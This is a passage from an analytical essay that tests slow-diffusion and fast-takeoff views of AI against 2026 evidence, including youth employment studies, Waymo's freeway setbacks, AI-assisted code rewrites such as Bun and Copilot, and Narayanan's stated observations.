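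The ordinary state of the economy matters most for people who combine Christiano's position with an early date for powerful AI. A four-year doubling of output that began in January 2027 wouldn't finish until the end of 2030. If AI can replace every human AI researcher in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, and output first doubles within one year soon afterwards, the four-year doubling won't have time to finish first. Takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's measure, even if AI's abilities had risen smoothly.

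### Young workers

Employment data might reveal a change before it is large enough to affect GDP. The most detailed American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how easily a language model could do their tasks.

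They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept up with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap had been 15% in July 2025. It arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because they lost more of the ones they had.

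Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users tend to hand Claude whole tasks, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. High interest rates or remote work can't easily explain this pattern, but there are other reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. In their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they don't know whether the trend will speed up, level off or reverse.

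French data show a similar change in hiring. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But contract terminations have also fallen, and total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

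Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Young people had also become less likely to be hired for jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). In the United States, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to study recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They found no jump compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

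These results conflict less than they seem to, because a young person who can't get an exposed job may take a different one. Employment in exposed jobs would then fall without unemployment rising. One would also expect to see an effect first in hiring, since a firm can stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone or reorganising its work. If AI caused most of the 19% gap, it changed the prospects of one group of workers in under four years. That is quick, but Narayanan and Kapoor forecast decades for society as a whole, and total employment looks much as they would have expected.

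### Driverless cars and rewritten programs

The slow-diffusion view makes a more specific prediction about which uses of AI should spread first. AI works well in both driverless cars and software, so they are good cases to compare.

| Stage | Driverless cars | Rewriting large programs |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Software that learns to drive, after over two decades of work | Language models that can write code |
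| Innovation | Taxis without a driver | Agents that can edit and run whole programs |
| Early adoption | Over half a million rides a week on city streets | Individual engineers and software companies |
| Adaptation | Regulators are still deciding where the cars may go | Companies are still working out who supervises and checks the agents |

In Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). California nevertheless barred them from freeways on 11 November, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for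 the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it couldn't yet fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

Meanwhile, engineers were using AI agents to rewrite very large programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript with about 535,000 lines of code, into the programming language Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. The engineer who did most of the work, with a team's support, put the cost of the AI at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line. He estimated that the job would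 once have taken a whole team a year or two.

The harm that mistakes can cause explains much of the difference. A mistake by a self-driving car can kill someone immediately, while a faulty line in a rewritten program does no harm if somebody finds it before release. The company can also keep using the old program until the new one is ready.

Mistakes in software are also much easier to find than mistakes in driving. An engineer can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results within minutes. Developers of driverless cars can't check them that way, so they need a very long record on real roads. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. If driverless cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have about a 5% chance of going 300 million miles without a fatal crash, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A company's cars would therefore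 need to go that far without one for the company to be 95% confident that they were safer, and a major change to the software would put some of that evidence in doubt.

Regulation also adds delay. GitHub could rewrite its own program without permission, but a state can take self-driving cars off the road because of a few alarming incidents, even if their average record is excellent. This can be reasonable, because a good average doesn't show that the cars can handle unusual situations such as a closed freeway.

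All of this fits what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted about high-stakes uses. They also predicted, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that controlling AI would make up a growing share of people's work. The software cases, such as one engineer supervising Claude for 11 days, fit that prediction.

But the software cases also show how fast a use can spread when these obstacles are missing, and AI research itself depends heavily on software. These cases may not be typical even of programming, though. People write about their successes more often than their failures, and both projects came from companies that make tools for programmers. A rewrite also starts with an exact standard of success that a new project lacks, which is that the program should do what the old one did.

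### Have Narayanan's observations come true?

In 2025, Narayanan named several things that would change his mind. The table lists the main ones from the dialogue and two smaller ones about context and cybersecurity. None had clearly happened by December 2026.

| Observation | State of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Skills from games or simulations transfer to open-ended work | Not shown, and hard to test from outside |
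| Developers build a real-world ability mostly in a laboratory | Not shown for driving or legal work |
| An agent does errands reliably, however slow or expensive it is | Not shown |
| A general assistant works well enough that he wants to use it | Not shown |
| AI companies let AI lead teams, buy things and move large sums | Mostly hidden |
| Better reasoning makes up for a poor grasp of context | Partly, in games |
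| AI helps attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity | Unclear |

Outsiders can't easily test whether skills transfer because, as Cotra pointed out, they don't know what a company trained its model on. An impressive result on a task that seems new may come from training on something very similar. Kirgis and colleagues' tests of agents on open-ended research are some evidence against transfer, since the agents ran experiments well but judged them badly.

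Waymo's cars needed years on real roads, so their driving ability didn't come out of a laboratory. Programming is closer to what Narayanan had in mind, but it is a weak test of his claim. Practising on code in a data centre is nearly the same as writing code for a customer, so an agent has little left to learn from the real world.

Narayanan wanted to see AI run errands reliably at any price, and said he had seen no sign that more computing power alone could make that possible. The research agents still had money left when they failed, so lack of money wasn't the cause. The best model in Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work did better, but it got only about two thirds of the work right, and few people would let an assistant with that record book their flights.

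Narayanan himself partly decides whether an assistant is good enough for him to want to use it. In November 2026, he and his colleagues still saw a growing gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones, which suggests he wasn't yet satisfied.

The observation about authority inside AI companies would have affected him most, and it is the hardest to check. METR found that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of training, which suggests that people were in charge of the central decisions at Anthropic. But METR's public findings are about research and give little idea of whether AI approves purchases or manages staff.

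Narayanan also informally tested whether models understood their context. He played rock-paper-scissors with each new model and let it go first, so he could see its move and win every time. When he asked why he was so good at the game, he got answers such as "You must be really good at reading robot minds!" He doubted that better reasoning could make up for such a poor grasp of the situation, but said that experimental evidence would shift his view. The high scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, are the closest to such evidence. But those games give players clear feedback, which office work often doesn't.

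He said he could be persuaded that there was some level of ability at which to "apply the brakes" if cybersecurity shifted in favour of attackers as AI improved. He wanted regular contests between automated attack and defence, like the Cyber Grand Challenge that the US defence research agency DARPA held until 2016. The 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview show that AI became much better at exploiting flaws, but defenders can use the same model to decide which flaws to fix first, so we can't tell from them which side benefits more.

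So the slow-diffusion view has passed most of the observable tests, although vague wording made several of them hard to fail. Narayanan still became more interested in self-improving AI during this period, which suggests that the list omitted something that could influence him.

### Effects that arrive late

The same evidence also fits a view in which the outside world changes little at first and then very quickly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains how this could happen by dividing the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. Even if the AI-driven part grows extremely fast, it has little effect on total growth while it is small.

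In the invented example below, the AI part of the economy starts at 0.1, and the rest starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Growth in total output if the AI part triples every year | Growth if it increases fivefold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 8% | 44% |
| 5 | 16% | 145% |
| 6 | 37% | |
| 7 | 78% | |
| 8 | 129% | |

If the AI part of world output triples every year, takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because total output roughly triples over years 4 to 7 before it first doubles within one year. If the AI part grows fivefold a year, takeoff is fast, because total output is only 75% higher after four years and then more than doubles in the fifth. AI Impacts estimates that world output last sped up that abruptly before 3000 BC.

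The two columns look nearly the same in the first year. That year's data also can't rule out a third possibility, in which the AI part soon stops growing quickly and nothing dramatic follows. OpenAI's revenue does little to distinguish these possibilities either. If it tripled three more times, it would reach $1.35 trillion a year, still only about 1% of world output, and it may not grow that much, since it recently went two months without growth.

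Effects could also come late if, as Cotra suggested, companies keep their best AI for research and do just enough product work to satisfy investors. Narayanan replied that the companies had been forced, perhaps reluctantly, to put much more effort into products than they had hoped. OpenAI's revenue gives him some support, since earning $10 billion in a quarter requires serious products. But revenue doesn't show how much OpenAI uses its best AI for research, and the company hadn't released the model behind its October mathematics papers.

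The ordinary economy of 2026 is therefore only weak evidence for favoring one view over the other. Suppose an economy like this one had a 95% chance of occurring under the slow-diffusion view and a 90% chance under the view that effects will come late. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now assign slow diffusion a probability of about 51%.

Narayanan objected to views of this kind. He said that if people who want governments to act can't name anything observable that should change gradually beforehand, their argument has the same structure as a warning that aliens might land tomorrow. Cotra suggested looking inside the AI companies, where the change should appear first. METR has since looked inside one company and found an acceleration. That answers part of Narayanan's objection, but METR couldn't measure how quickly hospitals, factories or governments would respond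 to what the company builds.
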